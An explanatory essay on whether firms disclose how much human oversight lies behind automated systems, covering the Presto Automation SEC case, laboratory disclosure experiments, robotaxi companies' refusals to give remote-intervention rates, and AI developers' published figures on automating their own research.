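When job applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI one, nearly four in five picked the AI, eWeek reports, although applicants rated it as less natural. They were one group in a field experiment that Jabarian and Henkel describe in *Voice AI in Firms*. In the other two groups, a recruitment company randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants may have chosen the AI for convenience, because it offered earlier appointments.

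These applicants got speed at the interview stage without giving up human oversight. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions, and they took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes as those from human-led sessions. The applicants' choice therefore doesn't show whether they would have accepted an AI that also decided whom to hire.

Fox News reports that Vivek Astvansh analysed more than 500,000 chats with a large North American retailer. Customers with questions about sensitive matters such as shipping or payment were far more likely to seek a human agent than to rely on the chatbot. In both the surveys and the chats, customers favoured human help more when the stakes were higher, but it remains unclear whether they prefer speed or a person overall.

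Firms also have to consider that admitting to using AI can reduce trust. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann, who published the experiments in 2025, found the loss whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell more when a third party exposed the use of AI than when users disclosed it themselves.

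That last result means a firm's best choice depends on how likely it is to be exposed. If a firm would lose 10 units of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed, it should stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. These numbers are only illustrative, though the experiments do support exposure being the larger loss. The experiments also concern the use of AI, not the absence of human review, so a firm that uses AI and checks all its work might lose trust without ever mentioning its reviewers. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

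Older experiments found a similar reaction. In a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, customers bought much less when they learned before a sales call that the caller was a chatbot. Chatbots have improved so much since then that the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest. Another early study, described in RetailWire's *Should retailers continue the chatbot deception?*, found that disclosing a chatbot reduced trust, which in turn reduced customer retention, in services that mattered a lot to customers. But disclosure helped when the chatbot couldn't solve the problem, because customers forgave a machine more readily than a person.

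### Selling automation and hiding the people

Some firms have more human involvement than their audience wants to see. If such a firm couldn't lie, it would have to stay silent and accept a low price in a market that values automation. Presto Automation, an American restaurant-technology company, made false claims instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, describes the case in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

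Presto sold a system, Presto Voice, that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. The first version of Presto's own software only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers outside the restaurant, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. Even in a more advanced version that Presto began to test in June 2023, people entered about 70% of orders.

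Presto also told investors that it had achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted an intervention only when restaurant staff stepped in, so an order entered entirely by a worker abroad could still count as non-intervention. In January 2023 an executive objected that the company was publicising its accuracy without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Another executive had warned months earlier that customers would take "automation rate" to mean no supervision. An analyst who covered the company's shares did misread the figures, assuming that any human involvement counted as an intervention.

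Using people abroad was not necessarily bad for restaurants. One executive wrote that accuracy could reach 95% or more with humans involved, and a restaurant that wanted correct orders and fewer staff on site might have been content with that. Investors had a different interest, because Presto was presenting itself to them as a technology company with great potential for growth. While making misleading statements, it raised $55.5 million through a share placement connected with its stock-market listing and $9.5 million through another.

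Presto corrected its statements between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In January 2025 the SEC ordered it to stop violating the law, and Presto agreed without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's finances and its cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). A firm that expected the same treatment would have little reason to fear the penalty, though it might fear the investigation and publicity.

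The theory's rule that firms may stay silent but cannot lie depends here on how an intervention is defined, as well as on enforcement. Robotaxi companies also sell automation while employing people to help remotely, so they face the same question of whose help counts. For restaurants using the first version of Presto's own software, an auditor who counted everyone involved in an order, wherever they worked, would have found that no orders were completed without a person.

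## Whether audiences treat silence as bad news

Presto misled investors with the figures it published, but a firm can also mislead by publishing nothing if its audience draws no conclusion from its silence.

### The inference a buyer has to make

To treat silence as bad news, a buyer has to notice that a firm hasn't disclosed its oversight level, ask which firms would prefer not to, and lower her estimate to match. If oversight levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and she thinks the silent firms are those below 40, she should expect a silent firm to be at 20. If she ignores the reason for the silence, she will expect 50.

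In cursed equilibrium, a theory the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin published in 2005, people correctly predict how often others take an action but underestimate how much that action depends on what the others know. A fully cursed buyer may know that half of all firms are silent, but she assumes they are a random half.

Most people are probably somewhere between this buyer and the perfect sceptic. A number, χ, measures the size of the mistake, from 0 (no mistake) to 1 (fully cursed). If firms below a threshold x stay silent, their true average is x/2, but buyers estimate it as 50χ + (1 − χ)(x/2). When proof is free, the firm at the threshold gets x by proving its level, so x must equal that estimate, which gives x = 100χ/(1 + χ).

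| χ | Firms that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none above 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 | below 9 | $9 | $4.50 |
| 0.25 | below 20 | $20 | $10 |
| 0.5 | below 33 | $33 | $17 |
| 1 | below 50 | $50 | $25 |

When proof cost $10, firms below 20 also stayed silent, but buyers paid them the $10 they were worth on average. In this example buyers pay silent firms $20, and cheaper audits wouldn't help because proof is already free. Even when buyers are fully cursed, only below-average firms gain from staying silent, so customers' naivety can't fully explain why a firm with above-average oversight says nothing.

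### Forty-five rounds of hiding and guessing

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. The main sessions had 324 participants, who played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

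Someone with a 2 might hide it in the hope that the receiver will guess higher. If she reports it and the receiver guesses 2, she earns about 17 units (200 units were worth a dollar in most sessions). If she hides it, she earns 38 when the receiver guesses 2.5 but loses 29 when the receiver guesses 1. The theory predicts that receivers will always guess 1 after silence, so she should report.

One group of participants kept the same role throughout and another switched roles at random. Neither group learned the hidden number when a round ended. A third group also switched roles, but after each round its members saw the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the guess and their own earnings.

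| | Theory | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | any share | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Reported a 2 | 100% | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Reported a 3 | 100% | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Reported a 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Reported a 5 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
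| True average after silence | 1 | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Senders almost always disclosed good numbers, but across all three groups, most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 made sense without feedback, because receivers' guesses about hidden numbers were about half a point too high. If the numbers 1 to 5 stood for the five firms that review 0% to 100% of decisions, buyers would pay a silent firm about $32 when it was worth about $19 on average. The firm that reviews 25% of decisions would gain $7 by staying silent.

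Receivers guessed wrong because they misjudged what senders would report. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them how often senders had reported each number. Participants without feedback thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but 42% had, so they expected too many 2s among the senders who stayed silent. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average. Often the same person reasoned well as a sender and badly as a receiver. A procurement manager may therefore know why her own firm leaves a number out of its brochure but not wonder why a supplier does the same.

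Other explanations for the high guesses fit the evidence less well. A moderate dislike of risk would raise the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67. Receivers might also have guessed high out of kindness to senders, but in a repeat of the experiment at New York University, 26 participants guessed once more against a computer, where a low guess hurt nobody, and their guesses rose slightly. Small stakes don't seem to explain the mistake either, since receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the payoffs were ten times larger.

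The overestimate also appeared when the design changed. Jin and colleagues found that the 212 participants in New York, who all played without feedback, guessed 2.08 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.63. With ten secret numbers instead of five, 84 participants guessed 3.42 on average, and the true average was 2.62. Most participants in these experiments were students, though, and none was buying anything.

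### What feedback changed

In the group with feedback, the average guess after silence fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Participants who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess. Senders noticed the change and reported more often, although in the last five rounds a third of those with a 2 still hid it. Behaviour therefore came close to the theory's prediction but did not quite match it. Participants with feedback still underestimated how often senders disclosed a 2, by as much as participants without feedback did, so they seem to have learned to guess lower after silence but not which senders stayed silent.

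Summary statistics were no substitute for feedback. After round 45, the researchers showed participants how often senders in their session had reported each number, which was enough to calculate the right guess. In the changing-roles group without feedback, the average guess was 2.13 before and 2.17 after. In an earlier VoxEU article, the same researchers had called this remedy effective and more realistic than telling every consumer the truth after each purchase. The later analysis uses only about 100 guesses from before and 100 from after, so it can't rule out a small benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

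Competition among buyers might also correct the mistake. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey had buyers bid against each other for assets whose quality the seller could reveal or hide. The prices and quality of the undisclosed assets both unraveled. Auctions introduce their own biases, so the result may not be due to better reasoning about silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) had several senders compete, but the receiver was a computer following a fixed rule, so their experiment can't show whether people become more sceptical when some firms disclose and others don't.

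Vague statements may mislead audiences more than silence does. In a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, some senders with middling information used vague messages, and receivers misinterpreted them. Buyers who misinterpret silence would probably also misinterpret a claim that people review "between 25% and 50%" of decisions.

### Salad dressing and withheld films

Before the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most foods, producers could choose whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the law. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, so the producers of the best products had disclosed, as the theory predicts. But disclosure stopped there, and the unlabelled dressings still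 varied widely in fat content, although labels were cheap and credible.

When nutrition labels became compulsory, the salad dressings highest in fat lost a significant share of their sales, so their buyers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings. Those buyers weren't necessarily naive. A rational shopper who knows that unlabelled dressings vary in fat will judge them by their average, and will stop buying the fattest once she can tell them apart. Mathios's results show that unraveling was incomplete but don't show why.

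Films provide a closer test of what audiences believe. Studios usually show a film to critics before release but sometimes withhold it, a practice called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box-office revenue. Viewers also seemed disappointed afterwards. If audiences had inferred that studios hide bad films, a withheld film would have earned no more than a reviewed film of the same quality.

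Moviegoers would have been right to be suspicious of films withheld from critics before release. A companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), reports that critics eventually rated these films about 32 percentile points below reviewed ones. Studios withheld 6% of films from 2000 to 2005 and 18% from 2006 to 2009. The revenue premium for withholding was also larger in the later years, so audiences were not learning to distrust withheld films.

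The companion paper explains the pattern by how many steps ahead people reason. The simplest moviegoers think studios withhold films from critics at random, so they expect a withheld film to be average. Studios that anticipate this withhold every below-average film. Moviegoers who anticipate that response expect a withheld film to rate 25 out of 100, and so on. A model that mixes people at these different levels fitted the data better than one in which everybody reasons perfectly, because perfect reasoners would never pay a premium for an unreviewed film.

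Naivety may not explain the whole premium. Brown and colleagues caution that they can't show that withholding a film raises its revenue, since studios choose which films to withhold. Thrillers and horror films, for example, made up about 45% of the withheld films but only about 14% of the reviewed ones. If naivety were the cause, the premium should also shrink after the first weekend, because critics' ratings of a withheld film are available by the Monday after it opens. Yet their regressions imply a premium of about 23% for the opening weekend and 34% for the film's whole run. Another result is more consistent with naivety. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found no premium in foreign markets or DVD sales, where audiences had more time to hear about a film's quality.

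Moviegoers who watch a bad film learn that it was bad, but they may never connect this with the missing reviews, whereas the laboratory screen showed the true number and the sender's silence together. Like moviegoers, an AI firm's customers would have to make the connection themselves, linking a bad outcome to a figure that the firm never published.

### Schools and restaurants that could have boasted

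Unlike film studios, some of the best business schools and restaurants keep quiet. Luca and Smith (2015), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that lower-ranked MBA programmes were less likely to display their rankings on their websites. But the top schools in Bond and Zeng's account also kept quiet, so an applicant who took silence as the worst news would have ranked some of the best schools last.

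Some American cities and counties send restaurants a card with their hygiene grade, so a restaurant can disclose its grade just by putting the card on the door. Most restaurants don't post the card unless the law requires them to, according to Jin and colleagues. The top-rated restaurants that Bond and Zeng describe kept their grades off the door under a voluntary scheme of this kind, which Bederson, Jin and co-authors studied in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2018).

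Some restaurants with top hygiene grades don't display them. Naive customers can't explain this, because a top-graded restaurant would gain by showing its grade to people who assumed it was average. The restaurant may lose little by staying silent because its regulars already trust the kitchen or its customers don't look at hygiene grades. A diner who avoided every restaurant without a card would miss some of the cleanest kitchens.

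A good reputation is a weaker reason to excuse silence from an AI firm about its human oversight than silence from a business school or a restaurant. Applicants can look up a school's rank in a magazine, and a restaurant's regulars have eaten there without falling ill. But an AI firm's reputation for good products could come entirely from the quality of its models, so customers can infer little from it about how many decisions people check.

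### Customers who never find out

A customer of an AI firm is in much the same position as the participants without feedback, and often a worse one. Suppose a lender's system gets 4% of decisions wrong when nobody reviews them and 2% when someone does, and an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody checked her case. If the decision turns out to be wrong, she should raise that chance to 67%. If it turns out to be right, as it will for at least 96 applicants in 100, she should lower it to 49.5%. She can make either update only if she learns whether the decision was right, and a rejected applicant rarely finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

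An organisation that buys thousands of decisions is better placed to judge a supplier, because it can check some of them itself. It would need to check about 750 to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence. But a supplier with an excellent model and no reviewers could have the same error rate as one with a poor model and many reviewers, so the buyer still wouldn't know whether anyone could stop the system if it started to fail.

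Accidents and lawsuits sometimes expose a silent firm's records, which gives buyers something like the feedback in laboratory experiments. The exposed firms will tend to be those with the worst oversight, so buyers who learned only from these cases could become too suspicious of other silent firms. If accidents are rare, buyers may also forget one before the next occurs.

### Borrowed scepticism

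Firms may have reason to disclose even if only some customers are sceptical. If some buyers reason perfectly about silence and the rest are fully cursed, the formula for χ still holds, but χ is now the share of a firm's revenue that comes from the cursed buyers. A hospital supplier that earns 90% of its revenue from sceptical professionals would stay silent only if its oversight level was below 9. A consumer app with no sceptical customers could stay silent at any level below 50.

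Professional buyers can also ask suppliers directly. A hospital can put the question in its tender documents and score a blank answer as zero, so nobody has to work out why it was left blank. This rule is unfair if some suppliers have never counted their reviews. In the earlier market of 400 firms, 100 unmeasured firms would score zero even though their average level was 50. A fairer tender could give suppliers six months to start counting.

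Professionals aren't always sceptical, however. The laboratory's receivers did no better when the stakes rose or when they had experience of hiding numbers themselves, and the analyst who misread Presto's intervention figures covered the company professionally. And if a supplier answers the hospital in confidence, the hospital's scepticism doesn't protect anyone else.

Insurers have the best chance of getting repeated feedback on what silence means. An insurer that covered the mistakes of 200 AI firms, 50 of which disclosed their oversight, could compare their claims with those of the other 150 every year. If the silent firms cost it twice as much on average, it could charge them more without knowing why they were silent, and a firm with good oversight would save money by proving it. This would work only if claims were frequent enough to show a pattern. The worst failures of oversight may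 be too rare for that, and the AI systems may change before the claims arrive.

The film evidence suggests that journalists can't easily make the public sceptical of silence. Critics reviewed the withheld films within days, but those films kept their premium. A newspaper could list ten AI firms that declined to reveal how many decisions people review, but this would resemble the summary statistics that left the laboratory guesses unchanged. If reporters obtained the internal records of two of those firms and published the share of decisions that anyone had checked, readers would see the silence and the hidden number together, as the participants who received feedback did.

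## What robotaxi companies said about human intervention

Audiences often don't notice when a firm leaves something out, but a direct question makes the omission obvious. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, sent the same 14 questions to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and Waymo is the leading operator of robotaxis, or driverless taxis.

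All seven companies use remote assistance. When a vehicle needs help deciding how to proceed, it contacts a person in an operations centre, who looks at its camera images and suggests what to do. The driving software then decides whether to follow the suggestion. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can also drive the vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

Senator Markey (2026) asked seven robotaxi companies how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the vehicle's driving plan. Together these figures give an intervention rate. All seven refused to provide them, according to his office's summary of their responses, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). If unraveling had worked here, the company whose vehicles need the least help would have answered, and others would have followed to avoid looking worse.

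### What the seven letters gave instead

Aurora wrote only that the frequency of human intervention "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table compares this response with the other six letters.

| Company | On how often people help | A related fact it did give |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies"; operating details are proprietary | Staff work in Texas and Pennsylvania |
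| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, isn't comparable between firms and is confidential | Messages take 100 to 140 milliseconds to reach staff |
| Motional | No figure and no reason | Unusual static obstacles fell from 90% of remote sessions to 6% |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal confidential information | 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incident |
| Tesla | Left the question out; cited trade secrets in general | All remote staff are employees in the US |
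| Waymo | Trade secret; the raw number of requests is "not material" | About 70 agents on duty and over 3,000 vehicles |
| Zoox | No figure and no reason | All remote staff work in the US |

The companies were more open about where their remote staff work and what licences they hold. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. The other companies employ remote staff only in the United States and require a US licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Waymo reported a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figure.

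### Seventy agents and three thousand vehicles

Waymo also published its staffing figures in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026), adding that its vehicles drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, there are about 43 vehicles per agent, although the true ratio is lower if some vehicles are parked. Waymo had said in its letter that operator-to-vehicle ratios were too confidential to share.

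Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) treats Waymo's staffing figures as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts them with China, where regulators long required one remote operator for every three vehicles.

But the figures only loosely limit how often people intervene. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. Waymo says a session typically lasts only seconds. If the average is 20 seconds and agents are always busy, they help about five times per ride. If they are busy 5% of the time, they help about once every four rides. Some agents also deal with collisions and the police, which leaves less time for advice.

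Waymo therefore published a flattering measure and withheld a more informative one, though outsiders can't tell whether the withheld figure is unflattering. Waymo gave the number of agents because Markey had asked for it, but it volunteered its fleet size and number of weekly rides.

Motional's figure is even less informative, because it gives the share of remote sessions caused by static obstacles, not the number of sessions. That share fell from 90% to 6%, but if total sessions had risen from 1,000 to 20,000 a year, the number caused by static obstacles would have risen from 900 to 1,200.

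Five other companies replied at least two weeks after Waymo had published its staffing figures, but none disclosed in their letters how many agents they had on duty. Small fleets compare badly on vehicles per agent, since a company with 20 vehicles and two agents on duty has a ratio of only ten, however good its software is.

### Measurement, secrecy and embarrassment

The companies can't plausibly cite a lack of data as a reason not to disclose how often humans intervene. May Mobility regularly queries a database of its remote interactions, Tesla logs every remote action, and Aurora records each session. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Waymo should also be able to afford an independent check of its figures. The certification company TÜV SÜD already audited its remote assistance programme in 2025, visiting one site for several days, and counting sessions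 in Waymo's logs would add little to that work.

May Mobility's complaint that the numbers aren't comparable is stronger. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so a company that counted requests would report far more help than one that counted answers. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person changed the driving plan, which would have removed most of the difference. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests doesn't matter, but that doesn't justify withholding the proportion.

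Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla all claimed that their data on human intervention were trade secrets. Waymo argued in its letter that the data would show competitors its engineering progress and its strategy for expanding. This is plausible for a breakdown by city and hour, which could show a rival where Waymo's vehicles struggle. Rivals would find nothing to copy in a yearly average, though they could use it to see how far ahead or behind they were. Trade secrecy is therefore a better explanation for withholding the breakdown than for withholding the average.

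Embarrassment could explain both. These companies sell their vehicles as driverless, so their audience ranks them in reverse and sees less human help as better. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who argued that companies keep remote assistance quiet "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". But a reversed ranking doesn't by itself stop unraveling.

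Safety regulators might not accept that ranking anyway. A vehicle that rarely requests help may drive well, or it may fail to detect when it needs help. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Markey (2026) accepted that remote operators may be an important backup. But federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. An intervention rate would count that session the same as one that prevented a crash.

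Withholding intervention rates doesn't seem to have lost the companies many riders. Waymo was already providing over 400,000 paid rides a week without publishing its rate. It was also the only company with a permit to deploy fully driverless vehicles commercially in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Californians who distrusted Waymo for withholding the rate could take an ordinary taxi, but they had no other robotaxi service to switch to. None of this shows whether publishing the rate would have won or lost Waymo customers.

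In Markey's report, disclosing information also drew more criticism than withholding it. Two of the five main findings criticised Waymo alone for its overseas staff and their lack of US licences, and both relied on information that Waymo had provided. The finding on refusal to disclose the intervention rate covered all seven companies, so they shared the blame, although Tesla drew extra criticism for its refusal because its staff can take control of vehicles.

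### Why the company with the lowest rate stayed silent

Nobody outside the companies knows which has the lowest intervention rate, and the companies may not know either, since they can't see each other's figures. A company that published first would be taking a risk even if it believed its software was the best.

The greater obstacle may be that, before Markey asked, the public underestimated how much human help robotaxis need. Unraveling depends on buyers being right about the average firm, but many riders may have assumed that "driverless" meant no human help. Markey's report describes the companies' reliance on remote workers as largely unknown to the public. If three companies needed help 5, 10 and 20 times per 1,000 miles, and riders assumed that any robotaxi needed it only once in that distance, even the best company would look worse after revealing its rate.

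If riders learned that the average was about 12, unraveling could begin, and the companies at 5 and 10 would reveal their rates. Markey's investigation could have helped start this process by making people aware of remote assistance, but they couldn't learn the average from it because it didn't obtain any company's rate.

A large company can also have an alarming total even if its rate is low. If Waymo needed one session every 200 miles, its four million miles a week would involve 20,000 sessions. A rival that drove 20,000 miles a week and needed help every 50 would report only 400. A newspaper that printed the totals would make Waymo look much worse, even though its cars needed help less often per mile.

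Waymo had just seen how people might react. On 4 February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff worked in the Philippines. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, wrote that the "self-driving" label might deserve extra scrutiny, but noted that Waymo had described its remote staff in a 2024 blog post. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, recalls that three people contacted him after the hearing with a "gotcha" satisfaction, as though Waymo had admitted something shameful. A company that expected this reaction to a figure on human intervention would have reason to withhold it, even if the figure was good.

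The seven refusals could reflect either trade secrecy or fear of embarrassment, and this case can't show which. Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss the withheld information privately or through other channels, which fits either motive. An independent body could test which motive matters by offering to publish only an industry average. Companies worried about rivals should find that fairly easy to accept, but companies worried about the public would still object, because an average would show that driverless vehicles in general need human help. The companies might also have answered a regulator or a large client more fully than a critic who was considering new rules for them.

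### California's disengagement reports

California had already required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report, each year from 2014, how many miles they drove and how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called these events disengagements, and the reports gave the location and circumstances of each one. The last set announced before the rules changed covered more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

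Companies testing in California had to report disengagements, but they could still influence their figures. The rule didn't cover testing in other states, on private roads or in simulation, so a company could improve its rate by testing on California's easier roads and trying harder ones elsewhere. It also didn't cover vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so the figures excluded the commercial rides that most passengers took. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

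Critics disagreed about whether the reports counted too few interventions or too many. In a footnote to his questions, Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who told Reuters that he had intervened around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey called the explanation for this gap unclear, and the gap doesn't prove that Waymo misreported. The rule counted only takeovers that followed a failure or were needed for safety, so helping a vehicle around a blocked lane might not have qualified.

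In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV complained that companies were overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. A cautious company that recorded every takeover would have looked worse than one that recorded only those it judged necessary.

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking, miles driven and "vehicle immobilizations". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announces licensing and training standards for remote staff, with some provisions taking effect in stages. Most of the new reporting covers commercial services as well as tests, which closes the largest gap in the old rule.

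The new figures still won't show how often people help. Companies will have to report immobilizations, which occur when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. If a remote agent suggests a path and the vehicle drives on, that doesn't count as an immobilization, so companies won't have to report it.

### What followed between April and July 2026

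On 31 March, the day his office published its report, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. In June, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded that NHTSA fully investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. In the announcement, Senator Markey's office (2026) also complained that autonomous vehicle companies have to report little safety data to NHTSA.

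State lawmakers paid more attention to remote staff and emergencies than to intervention rates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill, considered in committee in April, that would set requirements for remote assistants and civil penalties for violations. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that Texas would require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a federal bill on the same problem, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

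Markey's AV Safety Data Act, which he had introduced five days before sending his questions, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries, but not the missing intervention rate (Senator Markey's office, 2026). After the seven refusals, he promised another bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, limits on delays and "robust reporting requirements" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Those requirements could cover the intervention rate, but his office did not say in the announcement whether they would.

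## What AI developers reveal about automating their own research

AI developers have volunteered figures on how their research divides between people and machines, whereas robotaxi companies wouldn't say how often people help their vehicles, even when a senator asked. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development (R&D) that Claude leads, with details of how it oversees its agents and allocates its computing power. OpenAI had published figures on its researchers' use of agents eleven days earlier, and published more in November. This could be the start of unraveling, in which each firm's disclosure makes the others' silence look worse.

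### How Anthropic scored its own work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes its main figure from a prototype index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, according to Mint, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

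Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed at least 64% of it. Anthropic placed none of the work at AL5.

*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, retells one of Anthropic's examples of work that Claude leads. After a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes an explanation. The task would count as AL4 whether the engineer then read every line of the repair or only the explanation. The index therefore records when people move from directing Claude closely to supervising it, but not how closely they supervise.

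Anthropic did the rating itself, examining internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to assign the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. 吕 writes that Anthropic also admitted the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. A stricter rater who moved a quarter of the led work down a level would cut the 26% to 19.5%, while a more generous one who moved a quarter of the collaborative work up would raise it to 42%.

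Another developer asked its staff to rate AI's autonomy instead. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on the developer's open model for mathematics and AI-driven search, reports that nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Their ratings ranged from L2, where AI follows a procedure that people have specified, to L4, where it plans and works independently towards goals that people set. The team concluded that a level for each task describes autonomy better than one level for the whole workflow. At L3, people must approve consequential decisions, an oversight requirement that Epoch's AL4 lacks. But the ratings are nine people's opinions about kinds of task, and a reader can't convert them into a share of work like Anthropic's 26%.

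### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports how long the company's agents run, what they cost and how often they succeed. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It published its methods with the measurements and called the methods preliminary.

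How long the agents run is a poor guide to how much research they do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the labour yields 3.1 times the scientific output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% on monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing code to run finished models.

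Part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI cautioned and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) repeats. For example, if researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers instead sent three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents.

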